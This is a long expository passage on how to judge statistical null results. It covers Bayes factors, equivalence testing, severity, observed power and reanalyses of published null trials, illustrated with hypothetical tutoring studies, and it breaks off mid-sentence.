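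The lump at zero matters for judging whether tutoring raises scores at all, but not for deciding whether the district should buy it. After Study A, a reader who gave exactly zero a 50% prior probability, with a τ of 0.2, thinks there is a 23% chance that tutoring raises scores. A reader with the same curve but no lump puts that chance at 83%. Both give a gain above 0.20 a probability below 0.1%, so they agree that the district should not buy tutoring.

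For small studies the exact form of the null hypothesis hardly matters. Berger and Sellke (1987) pointed out that the standard criticisms of testing an exact value depend on large samples. Replacing the lump at zero in Study A with a narrow normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, to represent effects that are nearly but not exactly zero, would change the factor only from 2.58 to 2.56. Cousins gives the general condition that the region counted as "zero" should be much narrower than the standard error. If a study cannot distinguish an effect of zero from one of 0.02, any support it gives to one also applies to the other.

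### Too small to matter

A reader who finds exact zeros implausible can ask instead whether the effect is smaller than the smallest effect that matters. Patra and Jha stress that this is a different claim from an effect of exactly zero, and it is usually the one decisions depend on. With one smooth prior over all effect sizes, the Bayes factor for the interval of effects too small to matter is simple to calculate. It is the odds after the study that the effect lies in that interval, divided by the same odds before the study.

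The table does this for an interval from −0.20 to 0.20, using smooth priors centred on zero.

| | Before | After Study A | After Study B | After Study C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability inside the interval, prior standard deviation 0.2 | 68% | 99.9% | 69% | 84% |
| Bayes factor for the interval | | 575 | 1.04 | 2.4 |
| Probability inside the interval, prior standard deviation 1.0 | 16% | 99.9% | 41% | 68% |
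| Bayes factor for the interval | | about 4,000 | 3.6 | 11 |

With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, Study A favours exactly zero by only 2.6 to 1, but it favours an effect too small to matter by 575 to 1. Both figures are correct, and reporting only the first would make a very informative study look weak.

Bartlett's problem remains, because the wider prior again produces larger factors. A reader who thinks effects are typically about 1.0 gives the interval little probability before the study, so the same data multiply its odds by more. But as the prior gets wider still, the interval's probability after the study levels off at 99.9% for Study A, 39% for Study B and 67% for Study C, whereas the probability of exactly zero goes to 100% for all three. The interval's probability is also more useful than its factor for a decision about tutoring.

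Lovric argues that moving to intervals is the only real solution to Lindley's paradox, and *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) also mentions it as a way round the paradox. Wagenmakers and Ly hold that the paradox does not depend on a single point. They say it will appear whenever the sceptic's prior is more concentrated around zero than the proponent's. A calculation with the narrow curve of width 0.02 partly supports them. For a result with a p-value of 0.05 from 409,600 pupils, the factor is 9.4 for both "nearly zero" and exactly zero. With 6.6 million pupils, the factor for exactly zero reaches 38, while the factor for "nearly zero" levels off at about 10, the ratio of the two priors' widths.

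So a significant result can still favour the sceptic, but this is no longer much of a paradox. The estimate from 6.6 million pupils would be 0.0015, which is probably different from zero but certainly too small to matter. Lovric concedes that the Bayes factor behaves as before, but says the conflict disappears because the frequentist now tests the same interval. No statistical rule can determine where the interval ends, so someone must decide using knowledge of the subject.

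## Can a null result be read without a prior?

A reader needs a prior to say how probable a worthwhile gain from tutoring is after Study A. Frequentists don't try to estimate that probability. Without using a prior, they calculate which effect sizes the data would reject and how often the same study would have given a different estimate if the effect had been a certain size. If the study is precise, the school district can learn most of what it wants to know from these results.

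### Inside and outside the interval

The 95% confidence interval excludes every effect that a test at the 0.05 threshold would reject. Study A's interval ends at 0.15, below any gain the district would pay for, while Study C's excludes only losses greater than 0.34 and gains greater than 0.44. Economists often read null results by what the interval excludes. *Accepting the Null* (Simonsohn, 2015) quotes a World Bank paper on whether financial training changes how often migrants send money home. The interval ran from −4.3% to 2.5%, and the researchers called this "a relatively precise zero effect".

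The effects inside the interval are harder to judge. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call them nonrefuted values and warn against concluding that the data refute any of them. A reader can be confident that the truth is near zero if these values cluster tightly around zero, but not if they range widely, as in Study C.

In the book chapter *How Not to Corrupt Power* (2019), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that treating all the values inside an interval alike is too crude, because the interval's edge depends on an arbitrary confidence level. A gain of 0.14 is inside Study A's 95% interval but outside its 90% interval, which ends at 0.13. The data are also more than seven times as probable if the true gain is 0.05 as they are if it is 0.15. A reader told only that both values are "not rejected" would not know this.

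### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, researchers try to reject every effect large enough to matter. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because they start from the hypothesis that the effect is large and need precise data to reject it. The smallest effect that matters, called the margin in this setting and written Δ, marks the boundary in each direction. The standard procedure, which Schuirmann set out in 1987 for comparing versions of a drug, has four steps:

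1. Choose Δ before seeing the data.
2. Test the hypothesis that the effect is −Δ or lower. Reject it if (estimate + Δ) / SE is above 1.645.
3. Test the hypothesis that the effect is Δ or higher. Reject it if (estimate − Δ) / SE is below −1.645.
4. If both tests reject, conclude that the effect lies between −Δ and Δ.

The cut-off is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because each test puts its whole 5% error rate in one tail. Running two tests does not raise the error rate, because the researchers must pass both. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

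| | Margin | z-value against −Δ | z-value against Δ | Larger p-value | Effect too small to matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 0.20 | 5.0 | −3.0 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Study A | 0.15 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.023 | Yes |
| Study A | 0.10 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.16 | Not shown |
| Study B | 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Not shown |
| Study C | 0.15 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.31 | Not shown |
| Study C | 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.40 | Not shown |

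Study C would also fail with the district's own margin of 0.20. No study of 100 pupils could pass with that margin, whatever its estimate, because its 90% interval would be 0.66 wide, and the range from −0.20 to 0.20 is only 0.40 wide. If tutoring does nothing, researchers need about 860 pupils for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.20.

Failing an equivalence test is not evidence that the effect is large. Studies B and C are inconclusive because their data rule out neither zero effect nor a worthwhile gain. An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. For example, pooling four studies like A gives a significant result that passes the equivalence test with a margin of 0.10.

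Equivalence tests replaced an older rule, the "power approach", under which researchers declared an effect negligible if the result was non-significant and the study had high power. Hoenig and Heisey, following Schuirmann, show that a more precise study can fail this rule when a less precise one passes. Study A passes, with 98% power for a gain of 0.20. If a larger study gave the same estimate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, the result would be significant, so researchers following the rule could not call the effect negligible, even though the upper end of the interval would be only 0.09.

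### Who sets the margin, and when

A researcher who can choose any margin can make almost any null result pass an equivalence test. Even careful authors can find two reasonable margins that give different answers. In an imaginary trial described by Harms and Lakens, pain fell by 1.9 millimetres more with meditation on a 100-millimetre scale (p = 0.10). They set the margin at 9 millimetres, because that is the change at which patients start to say they feel slightly better, and the trial passed easily at their strict threshold of 0.01. But they had planned the sample size around an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 4.5 millimetres. With that margin, the equivalence test gives a p-value of 0.013, and the trial narrowly fails.

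Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, consider the extreme case of a researcher who waits for the data and then picks the smallest margin that passes. That margin is just over 0.13 for Study A and just over 0.38 for Study C. Every study passes under this rule, even if the treatment has a large effect, so the 5% error rate is meaningless.

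They conclude that the margin must be independent of the data, and that choosing it in advance is only one way to ensure this. The maker of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, failed to show that it beat an older diabetes drug, and had set no margin for showing that it was at least not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still accepted that Afrezza was not much worse, because a standard margin for insulins already existed and the interval fell within it. A margin chosen in advance can also be a bad one. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met the margin they had set in advance, a 2-percentage-point difference in strokes and other clots, but the FDA's advisers judged it too generous. The agency refused approval because of this and worries about liver damage.

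For fields without a regulator, Campbell and Gustafson suggest that journals adopt default margins, which they compare to the default priors some Bayesians use. Like a default prior, a default margin stops researchers from adjusting it to get the answer they want, but it may have little to do with the effect in question. Asking independent experts or the people affected to set the margin seems better, and for tutoring the district is an obvious choice.

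Another option is to report the bound and leave its interpretation to readers. A report can fairly state that Study A's data exclude gains above about 0.13, as long as it doesn't add that 0.13 is negligible. Koobs and Koning (2026) develop this idea into a formal method in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*. They argue that a margin calculated from the data, which bounds the true effect with a stated probability, is more useful to decision makers than a pass or fail at a fixed margin. Their method uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It remains valid when someone chooses among the margins after seeing the data.

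### Small telescopes

Psychologists became interested in equivalence tests when they began repeating well-known experiments and often got null results. According to the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, one notable case was Daryl Bem's experiments, which seemed to show that people could predict the future. It is hard to say how large this ability would have to be to matter, since any at all would be astonishing.

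In *Small telescopes* (2015), Simonsohn avoids that question by taking the margin from the original study. If an astronomer reports seeing a planet through a small telescope, and a much better telescope shows nothing there, a planet might still exist, but the first astronomer could not have seen it. Similarly, an effect may be so small that the original experiment had little chance of detecting it. Simonsohn sets the margin at the effect size the original study had 33% power to detect. If the replication rejects effects that large, the original result was not good evidence of an effect, even if one exists.

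Suppose an earlier tutoring study of 100 pupils reported a significant gain. Its standard error was 0.20, so it had 33% power to detect a gain of about 0.31. Treated as a replication, Study A rejects a gain that large (z = −5.1). Study C does not (z = −1.3, one-sided p = 0.10), so it fails to replicate the earlier result but does not refute the original claim. Data Colada, the blog Simonsohn shares with two colleagues, explains that a replication needs about 2.5 times the original sample to have an 80% chance of rejecting the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect, if the true effect is zero.

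Simonsohn compared the small-telescopes method with a Bayesian one on 100 replications of psychology experiments. The Bayesian method tests zero against the effect someone would expect after seeing the original result. The two methods mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.9 overall and 0.72 among the non-significant replications. In one disagreement, an original study with 99 participants had found a very large effect of 2.14 standard deviations, and a replication with 14 participants found 0.26. The Bayesian test strongly supported zero because 0.26 is so far from 2.14. The small-telescopes method classed the replication as inconclusive because its interval extended to 1.14, an effect the original study would almost certainly have detected.

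The method's weakness is that a smaller original study produces a wider margin. If the original had only 40 participants, the 33% effect is almost half a standard deviation, so a replication could "accept the null" for an effect that a school district would pay for. Accepting the null here means only that the original study was too small to have shown the effect.

### Null claims in economics

Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, applied equivalence tests to peer-reviewed claims of no effect. Fitzgerald found 279 such claims in the abstracts of 158 articles published from 2020 to 2023 in the five most prestigious economics journals. More than 72% of the claims had no qualification, such as a mention of statistical significance or the size of the estimate. Fitzgerald could reproduce the results behind 135 of the claims, in 81 articles, from public data. These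 claims rested on 876 estimates, over 90% of which were non-significant.

The estimates came in many different units, so Fitzgerald converted each one to two common scales: standard deviations of the outcome, with a margin of 0.2, and the partial correlation, with a margin of 0.1. The partial correlation measures how closely two variables move together once other variables are held constant. By convention both margins mark a small effect, but they are lenient for economics, where more than a quarter of published estimates are smaller than a correlation of 0.1. An estimate that supports a claim of no effect should therefore pass easily.

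For the average claim, 36% to 39% of the estimates failed with the margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and 61% to 63% failed with the correlation margin of 0.1. The ranges come from different ways of averaging over claims and articles. Fitzgerald also asked 62 researchers on a forecasting platform what failure rates they would accept and what rates they expected.

| | Margin of 0.2 standard deviations | Margin of 0.1 correlation |
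|---|---|---|
| Acceptable failure rate (median answer) | 11% | 13% |
| Predicted failure rate (median answer) | 35% | 38% |
| Actual failure rate | 36–39% | 61–63% |

The researchers expected published null claims to fail far more often than they considered acceptable, and they were right. On the correlation scale, the claims failed even more often than they had predicted. Bringing that failure rate down to the 13% they would accept would require treating a correlation of 0.32 as negligible, and nearly three quarters of published effects in economics are smaller than that.

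The failure rates in Fitzgerald's study measure how often economists claimed more than their data could support, but not how many of the claims were false. They therefore don't establish Fitzgerald's conclusion that economists wrongly dismiss many real effects. The median estimate was only 0.036 standard deviations, and imprecision caused more of the failures than large estimates did. On the correlation scale, Fitzgerald's formula gives a standard error of about 0.075 for an estimate with the median amount of data. An estimate that imprecise would fail with a margin of 0.1 even if it were exactly zero.

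### Severity

An equivalence test gives a yes or a no at a single margin. Mayo's severity assessment grades every claim of the form "the effect is below δ". A statement of the underlying principle on Error Statistics (2026) is that a claim has not been well tested if the method makes it easy to accept the claim even when it is false. A null result is therefore good evidence against an effect only if an effect that large would very probably have produced a higher estimate. For a normally distributed estimate,

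severity of "the effect is below δ" = P(a higher estimate than the one observed, if the effect is δ) = Φ((δ − estimate) / SE)

If tutoring raises scores by 0.10, a study of Study A's size would give an estimate above 0.05 in 84% of repetitions, so the claim that the gain is below 0.10 has a severity of 0.84. The table lists severity and power side by side.

| Claim | Severity, Study A | Power, Study A | Severity, Study B | Severity, Study C | Power, Studies B and C |
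|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain below 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Gain below 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Gain below 0.20 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

Power is a more cautious version of the same idea, because it is calculated for the least favourable null result, one that only just misses significance. In the blog post *Power and Severity with nonsignificant results* (2026), Mayo quotes Neyman's 1955 paper replying to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap about a test that had failed to reject its null hypothesis. Neyman called it "a little rash" to gain confidence in a hypothesis from such a failure alone, but said the situation would be radically different if the test's power against the relevant effect were above 0.95. This goes further than the rule for action that Neyman usually defended. Mayo's severity calculation uses the actual estimate instead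 of the significance cut-off, so it separates Studies B and C, which have the same power.

Severity uses the same arithmetic as an equivalence test. It equals one minus the p-value from the upper of that test's two one-sided tests, so Study A's p-values of 0.16 and 0.023 correspond to severities of 0.84 and 0.98. The claim that the effect is below the upper end of a 95% interval always has a severity of 0.975. The advantage of severity is that you can see the whole range of claims without choosing a margin.

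High power supports different conclusions after a significant result than after a non-significant one, as Mayo explains in *How not to turn power on its head* (2026). Suppose a trial has a standard error of 0.35 and 80% power for an effect of 1, and its estimate is 0.7, which is just significant. Medical researchers sometimes take the high power as good evidence for an effect of at least 1. But an effect of 1 would have produced an estimate above 0.7 80% of the time, so the claim that the effect is above 1 has a severity of only 0.20. The claim that it is above 0.17 has a severity of 0.93. Another post on Error Statistics (2026) compares the mistake to reasoning that, because a fire alarm will very probably go off if a house is fully ablaze, an alarm means the house is probably ablaze. A silent alarm is good evidence that the house is not ablaze, but not that nothing smaller is burning.

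High power does not make a null result evidence that the effect is exactly zero. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland showed that a non-significant estimate can be closer to an effect the study had high power to detect than to zero. Suppose engineers test whether a plant's water is hotter than 150 degrees, with a standard error of 1 degree, and get an estimate of 151.8. This is not significant, and the test had about 85% power to detect a temperature of 153. Yet the data are about 2.5 times as likely if the temperature is 153 as if it is 150. Mayo answers that the null result supports only the claim that the temperature is below 153, which here has a severity of 0.88.

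### The same numbers as a flat prior

A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior will conclude that the probability of a gain below 0.10 is 84% after Study A and 60% after Study C. These probabilities equal the severities because the bell curve is symmetric. The chance that an estimate lands above 0.05 when the true effect is 0.10 equals the share of a curve centred on 0.05 that lies below 0.10.

Mayo nevertheless denies that 0.84 is the probability that the gain is below 0.10. For a frequentist, 0.84 is how often the method would have given a higher estimate if the true gain were 0.10. Mayo also rejects getting a probability by treating a hypothesis as a random draw from a collection. Even if half the hypotheses in an urn are true, it does not follow that a specific one, such as "this blood pressure drug works", has a 50% probability of being true.

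Mayo illustrates this with Isaac, a student who has passed a set of college-readiness tests. Students who are not ready pass 5% of the time, and those who are ready almost always pass. Isaac comes from Fewready, a town where one student in 1,000 is ready, so only about 2% of the students who pass there are ready. Mayo argues that this figure describes the town, not how well Isaac has demonstrated his readiness. A student with lower scores from a better-prepared suburb might have the same probability of being ready, but Isaac's scores would be better evidence of readiness.

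Bayesians can agree with much of this. They measure what the tests add by the likelihood ratio, which is 20 to 1 in favour of Isaac's readiness in either place. But an admissions officer who knows nothing else about the students and has to predict which of them will cope should use the 2%.

Severity and a flat prior also give different answers when researchers choose which result to report. Suppose they gave pupils ten different tests and published only the lowest of ten independent estimates, which was Study A's 0.05. If tutoring really raised scores by 0.15 on every test, at least one estimate would be that low 21% of the time, so the severity of "below 0.15" would fall from 0.98 to 0.79. Someone who applied a flat prior to the published estimate would still put the probability that the effect is below 0.15 at 98%. A Bayesian who knew about the other nine tests would avoid this mistake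 by changing the likelihood, but the standard formula does not account for how the result was selected.

In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, Glymour objects that severity does not improve with sample size as power does. If the true gain is exactly 0.10, the claim that it is below 0.10 will get a severity above 0.95 in 5% of studies at any sample size. These errors would vanish in large samples only if the standard for high severity rose with the sample size. Any method with a fixed error rate, including the ordinary p-value, has this problem, which resembles Jeffreys's complaint about thresholds set at a fixed number of standard errors. The problem matters less when the true gain is clearly below 0.10, because severity then approaches 1 as the sample grows.

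### Power calculated from the estimate

Researchers often interpret a null result by assuming that their estimate is the true effect and calculating the power their study had to detect it. This "observed power" adds no information. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after a null result. At least two journals asked for them as a matter of policy, and the statistics program SPSS could print observed power automatically.

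Observed power depends only on the p-value and the significance threshold. For a two-sided test it is

observed power = Φ(|z| − 1.96) + Φ(−|z| − 1.96)

A result exactly on the significance threshold has an observed power of 50%, and every non-significant result in such a test has less. A null result therefore can't have the high observed power that someone might cite as evidence of no effect. The tutoring studies show how misleading observed power is.

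| | Study A | Study B | Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Observed power | 17% | 24% | 6% |
| Power for a gain of 0.20 | 98% | 17% | 17% |

Someone who relied on observed power would dismiss Study A as too small, even though it had a 98% chance of detecting the smallest gain the district would pay for. They would also take Study B as the best support for "no effect" because it has the highest observed power, even though it has the lowest p-value. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

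They go too far when they extend the criticism to power calculated for a fixed effect after the data are in. In their example, two experiments give the same estimate but one is more precise. The precise experiment has higher power and also a lower p-value, so they find it nonsensical to call it the stronger evidence for the null hypothesis. Studies A and C fit this description. Judged by p-values, Study A gives weaker support for an effect of exactly zero, but it is much stronger evidence against a gain of 0.20, and power is relevant to the second question. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) also notes that not every power calculation done after data collection is invalid. The problem is using the study's own estimate as the assumed effect.

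Hoenig and Heisey are more convincing when they say that a confidence interval makes the power calculation unnecessary. The interval uses the estimate, which power for a fixed effect does not depend on. In their example, the estimate is 1.4 with a standard error of 1. The test had 95% power to detect an effect of 3.29, while the 95% upper bound from the data is 3.04.

### How probable is the effect now?

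None of these methods gives the probability that tutoring is worth buying. Harms and Lakens acknowledge that researchers who control error rates cannot know whether their conclusion from any single study is wrong. To weigh the programme's cost against its likely benefit, the district needs a probability for each possible gain, and getting those probabilities from the data requires a prior. People who read a severity of 0.84 or a 95% interval as a probability are using a flat prior without saying so. That prior makes a gain between 1 and 2 standard deviations five times as probable as one between 0 and 0.20, which nobody who knows schools would believe.

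Frequentists reply that any other prior is arbitrary. This objection is strong for Study C. After that study, a reader who expected a gain of 0.20 puts the probability of a gain below 0.10 at 43%, while a reader who expected zero puts it at 70%. After Study A, the same two readers put it at 80% and 86%. So the choice of prior matters most when the data are weak, but in that case frequentists also have little to offer beyond a wide interval and a failed equivalence test.

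Frequentist methods need judgement too, because researchers have to choose the margin and the error rates. The conventional rates of 5% for false alarms and 20% for missed effects imply that the first mistake is four times as bad as the second. Fitzgerald's median forecaster would have accepted about 9% and 15%. But researchers can at least argue about a margin without first agreeing on whether tutoring works, because these choices concern what matters and which mistakes are worse, rather than what is true, as a prior does.

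Hoenig and Heisey imagine a Bayesian calling the whole dispute foolish because researchers could simply calculate posterior distributions. They find that view philosophically attractive but set it aside, mainly because most data analysis was frequentist and seemed likely to stay so. Researchers can help both frequentists and Bayesians by publishing the estimate and its standard error. Frequentists can then calculate every interval, equivalence test and severity described here, and Bayesians can update any prior.

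## What do reanalyses of published null results find?

Most published trials report an estimate with a confidence interval, so anyone can calculate how strongly the data behind an old null result favoured "no effect". Several teams have done this for collections of results, and their main findings seem to conflict. In one collection, 91% of the null results favoured no effect, while in another, none of 936 did.

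There is no agreed method for choosing between such figures. *Approaches for reporting and interpreting statistically nonsignificant findings in evidence syntheses* (Sharifan, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 publications on the question. It found proposals ranging from intervals to Bayes factors, but no consensus, and no tests of the proposals on the people who would use them. Most of the disagreement between the figures disappears, though, once it is clear which alternative each team compared with "no effect".

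### The effect the researchers planned for

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, used the rival that the trial's own researchers had named. They went through the randomised trials that six leading medical journals published in 2021 and kept those with a null result for a main outcome and a stated effect that the trial was designed to detect. This gave them 169 null results from 130 trials. For each one they calculated the likelihood ratio for no effect over the planned effect:

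ln(likelihood ratio) = A²/2 − z × A

Here A is the planned effect divided by the standard error, and z is positive when the estimate is in the direction the researchers hoped for. The ratio equals 1 when z is half of A, so the data favour no effect whenever the estimate is less than half the planned effect.

Of the 169 results, 154 (91%) favoured no effect. The ratio was above 10 for 69% of them, above 100 for 52% and above 1,000 for 30%. The table shows how the ratio behaves in five of the trials. Its last column, calculated here from the published intervals, is the probability of any benefit under a flat prior.

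| Trial | Planned effect | Estimate (95% interval) | Ratio for no effect | Probability of any benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on fetuses with a hernia of the diaphragm: survival | ratio of 1.36 | 1.27 (0.99 to 1.63) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Celecoxib for colon cancer: relapse or death | ratio of 0.79 | 0.89 (0.76 to 1.03) | 1.05 | 93% |
| Pressure monitoring in heart failure: deaths and other events | ratio of 0.70 | 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05) | 9.6 | 92% |
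| Chlorhexidine or iodine before surgery: wound infection | ratio of 0.67 | 0.97 (0.82 to 1.14) | 15,132 | 64% |
| Omega-3 supplements: depression score | −0.5 points | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 10¹⁴⁶ | 7% |

The celecoxib and heart failure trials had almost the same estimate and interval, but their ratios differ by a factor of nine because the heart failure researchers planned for a larger benefit. If they had planned for 0.79, as the cancer researchers did, the same data would have favoured a benefit by 1.3 to 1.

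The p-value predicts these ratios poorly (the rank correlation is 0.16), partly because it ignores the direction of the estimate. In a trial with 90% power for its planned effect (A = 3.24) and a p-value of 0.10, the data are almost neutral between no effect and the planned effect if the estimate is in the direction of benefit, but favour no effect by about 40,000 to 1 if it is in the direction of harm.

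Perneger and Gayet-Ageron suggest that research on a treatment should probably stop when the ratio exceeds 100, because a ratio of 100 would take even a reader who began 90% confident in the planned effect down to 8%. The main weakness of the approach, they say, is that researchers may exaggerate the effect they expect, because a larger planned effect justifies a smaller and cheaper trial. A moderately good result will then look like strong support for no effect. Readers who distrust the planned effect can put their own into the formula.

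Three years later the two joined a larger team to reanalyse the same 169 results. In *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results*, Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues (2026) combined each result with a flat prior and calculated the probability that the new treatment was better than its comparator. This probability was above 90% for 26 results (15%) and above 95% for 12 (7%). One of the 12 came from a trial of the drug blinatumomab in young people with relapsed leukaemia. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of relapse or death, was 0.70 (0.47 to 1.03). The investigators reported no statistically significant difference, but the reanalysis gave a 96% probability of some benefit and a 74% probability of a reduction of at least 20%.

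Even if no treatment did anything, chance alone would put about 8% of null results, or 13 of the 169, above 90%, because under a flat prior the probability passes 90% whenever z is above 1.28. About 3% would pass 95%. The observed counts are roughly double those expected by chance, which suggests that some of these treatments work, though it doesn't identify which ones. The team also tried a prior they call heavily sceptical on the 113 results expressed as ratios, and the number above 90% fell only from 23 to 20. That prior is less sceptical than its name suggests, since it gives a one-in-five chance that a treatment cuts the risk by 30% or more.

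The two analyses are compatible. The heart failure trial's estimate is well short of the planned effect but still some way from zero, so the data favour no effect over the planned effect by almost 10 to 1 and also give a 92% probability of some benefit under a flat prior.

### Default Bayes factors

Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, compared the hypothesis of no effect with a range of possible effects. Of the 207 original articles in the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 45 reported a null result for a main outcome. They kept the 36 that compared proportions, such as death rates, and whose results were still non-significant when recalculated, which gave them 43 null results. Every Bayes factor favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The Bayes factors ranged from 2.4 to 561, and only three were below 3.

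Two of their trials had p-values near 0.9. In the first, doctors treating heart attacks opened the blocked artery with or without also removing the clot. Among about 5,000 patients per group, 6.89% died with clot removal and 6.98% without it, and the Bayes factor for no effect was 77.7. In the second, doctors looked for hidden cancers with or without an extra scan. They missed 5 of 19 cancers with the scan and 4 of 14 without it, and the Bayes factor was 2.7. Across all 43 results, the strength of the evidence correlated more strongly with sample size (0.72) than with the p-value (0.29).

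The default alternative in these tests treats every pair of rates as equally likely. For the heart attack trial, a death rate of 7% in one group and 60% in the other was as probable beforehand as 7% and 6%. Under this alternative the Bayes factor is approximately

BF ≈ (0.40 / SE) × exp(−z²/2)

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two proportions. In the heart attack trial SE is 0.0051, and the formula gives 78. It also shows why no result could easily have gone the other way. At the edge of significance the factor is 0.058 / SE, which is above 1 whenever SE is below 0.058. Any trial with about 150 patients per group is that precise, whatever the rates. In a trial of that size or larger, a null result will always favour no effect under this default.

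Hoekstra and colleagues believe that their finding of strong but variable support would hold under a broad range of priors, but the heart attack trial suggests otherwise. If the alternative is that removing the clot changes the death rate by roughly a fifth, up or down, the Bayes factor for no effect falls from 78 to 2.9. The data still favour no effect over a reduction of exactly 20% by 64 to 1. As with Study A, they are strong evidence against a worthwhile benefit but weak evidence that the benefit is zero rather than tiny.

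Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, used a narrower alternative on 35 fertility trials from four leading medical journals. Their prior for the logarithm of the odds ratio was a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, which puts most of its weight on odds ratios between about 0.14 and 7. Nine trials had a significant result. In 22 of the other 26, the Bayes factor favoured no effect by more than 3 to 1, and in four it was inconclusive. The support was moderate, with none of the 22 factors much above 10.

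Gao and colleagues report that halving or doubling the prior's standard deviation did not change their conclusions. But the Bayes factors hardly changed either, and in several trials they were identical to four decimal places. By the Bayes factor formula given earlier, doubling the prior's width should nearly double the support for no effect in trials this precise. The researchers may have varied the prior for the baseline success rate instead of the one for the treatment effect. Halving the width of the treatment prior should roughly halve all 22 Bayes factors, leaving only about half of them above 3. A fertility doctor who doubts that any refinement of technique could triple the odds of a birth should therefore treat the 22 Bayes factors as weaker support for no effect than the article suggests.

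### Repeating a null result

Null results look less informative in laboratory research, where samples are often small. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) examined 15 effects that the original researchers had treated as null. The effects came from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, in which laboratories repeated well-known cancer experiments. The project counted a repeat as a success if both the original and the new result were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met this criterion.

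Pawel and colleagues object that a laboratory can nearly always succeed under this rule by running a tiny experiment. They applied two stricter rules to the 15 pairs of studies. The first required both studies to pass an equivalence test with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, and four pairs met it. The second required a Bayes factor above 3 in favor of no effect in both studies, and one pair met it. To get 11 successes from the equivalence test, they would have needed a margin of more than 2 standard deviations, which would treat very large effects as negligible.

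Two pairs of experiments received the same verdict, but only the second pair gave evidence for no effect. In the first pair, the original experiment and its replication both had large effect estimates and very small samples. The equivalence tests had p-values of 0.75 and 0.88, and the Bayes factors very slightly favoured an effect. In the second pair, the samples were larger and the estimates smaller. The equivalence tests had p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, and the Bayes factors favoured no effect by 5.0 and 4.1 to 1.

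The two methods gave different results for a third experiment, which had samples of 514 and 1,153. Its data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with one inside the equivalence margin, so the Bayes factor gave evidence against "no effect" while the equivalence test gave evidence that the effects were too small to matter.

A larger experiment would have helped in most of the other cases. If an effect is truly zero, researchers need about 31 animals or samples per group for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 0.74. The Bayes factors were more favourable to no effect in four pairs of studies from psychology and experimental philosophy, where samples are typically larger, but only one of those pairs passed the equivalence test.

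### A result that could not have come out otherwise

The figure of none out of 936 comes from Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating evidential strength of statistically nonsignificant meta-analyses with likelihood ratios*. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies. The team took meta-analyses from 2025 reviews by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, and kept those with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.20. They compared no effect with the observed effect, meaning the pooled estimate. They found weak evidence for the observed effect in 693 cases (74%) and classed the other 243 as inconclusive.

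No data could have made this comparison favour no effect. When the rival is the observed effect, A equals z, and the formula from the previous team becomes

ln(likelihood ratio) = z²/2 − z² = −z²/2

The likelihood ratio for the observed effect against no effect is exp(z²/2), which is never below 1 because no effect size fits an estimate better than the estimate itself. For p-values between 0.05 and 0.20, the ratio must lie between 6.8 and 2.3. The split between "weak evidence" and "inconclusive" therefore reflects only how many p-values were near 0.05 and how many were near 0.20.

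A second, more useful analysis took 732 of the meta-analyses and compared no effect with effect sizes fixed in advance. The same data favoured no effect over a small effect in 20% of cases, over a medium one in 55% and over a large one in 75%.

The same group's companion study has a similar problem. Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues (2026), in *Area under the likelihood curve as a measure of evidential weight*, took 1,108 meta-analyses with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20 and measured how much of the area under each likelihood curve lay on the estimate's side of zero. The average was 94%. As under a flat prior, that share always equals one minus half the p-value, so it had to fall between 90% and 97.5%. P-values spread evenly across the range would give an average of 93.75%.

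For 854 of the meta-analyses, the team knew which direction was good for patients, and on average 35% of the area under each curve lay on the harmful side. If about 94% of each curve's area is on the same side as its estimate, roughly a third of the estimates leaned towards harm and two thirds towards benefit. If none of the treatments had any effect, the split should be about even.

Both studies also leave out most null results, because they include only those with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20. More than two thirds of the null results that Perneger and Gayet-Ageron collected had a p-value of 0.25 or more.

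### Effects estimated from 23,551 trials

All the comparisons so far require someone to choose a rival to the null, whether the planned effect, a default curve or the estimate itself. We can instead estimate typical effects from past trials. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2024) does this with the main results of 23,551 trials in the Cochrane database.

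They never see the true effects, but they can recover their distribution from the z-values. An estimate is the true effect plus chance error, so after division by the standard error,

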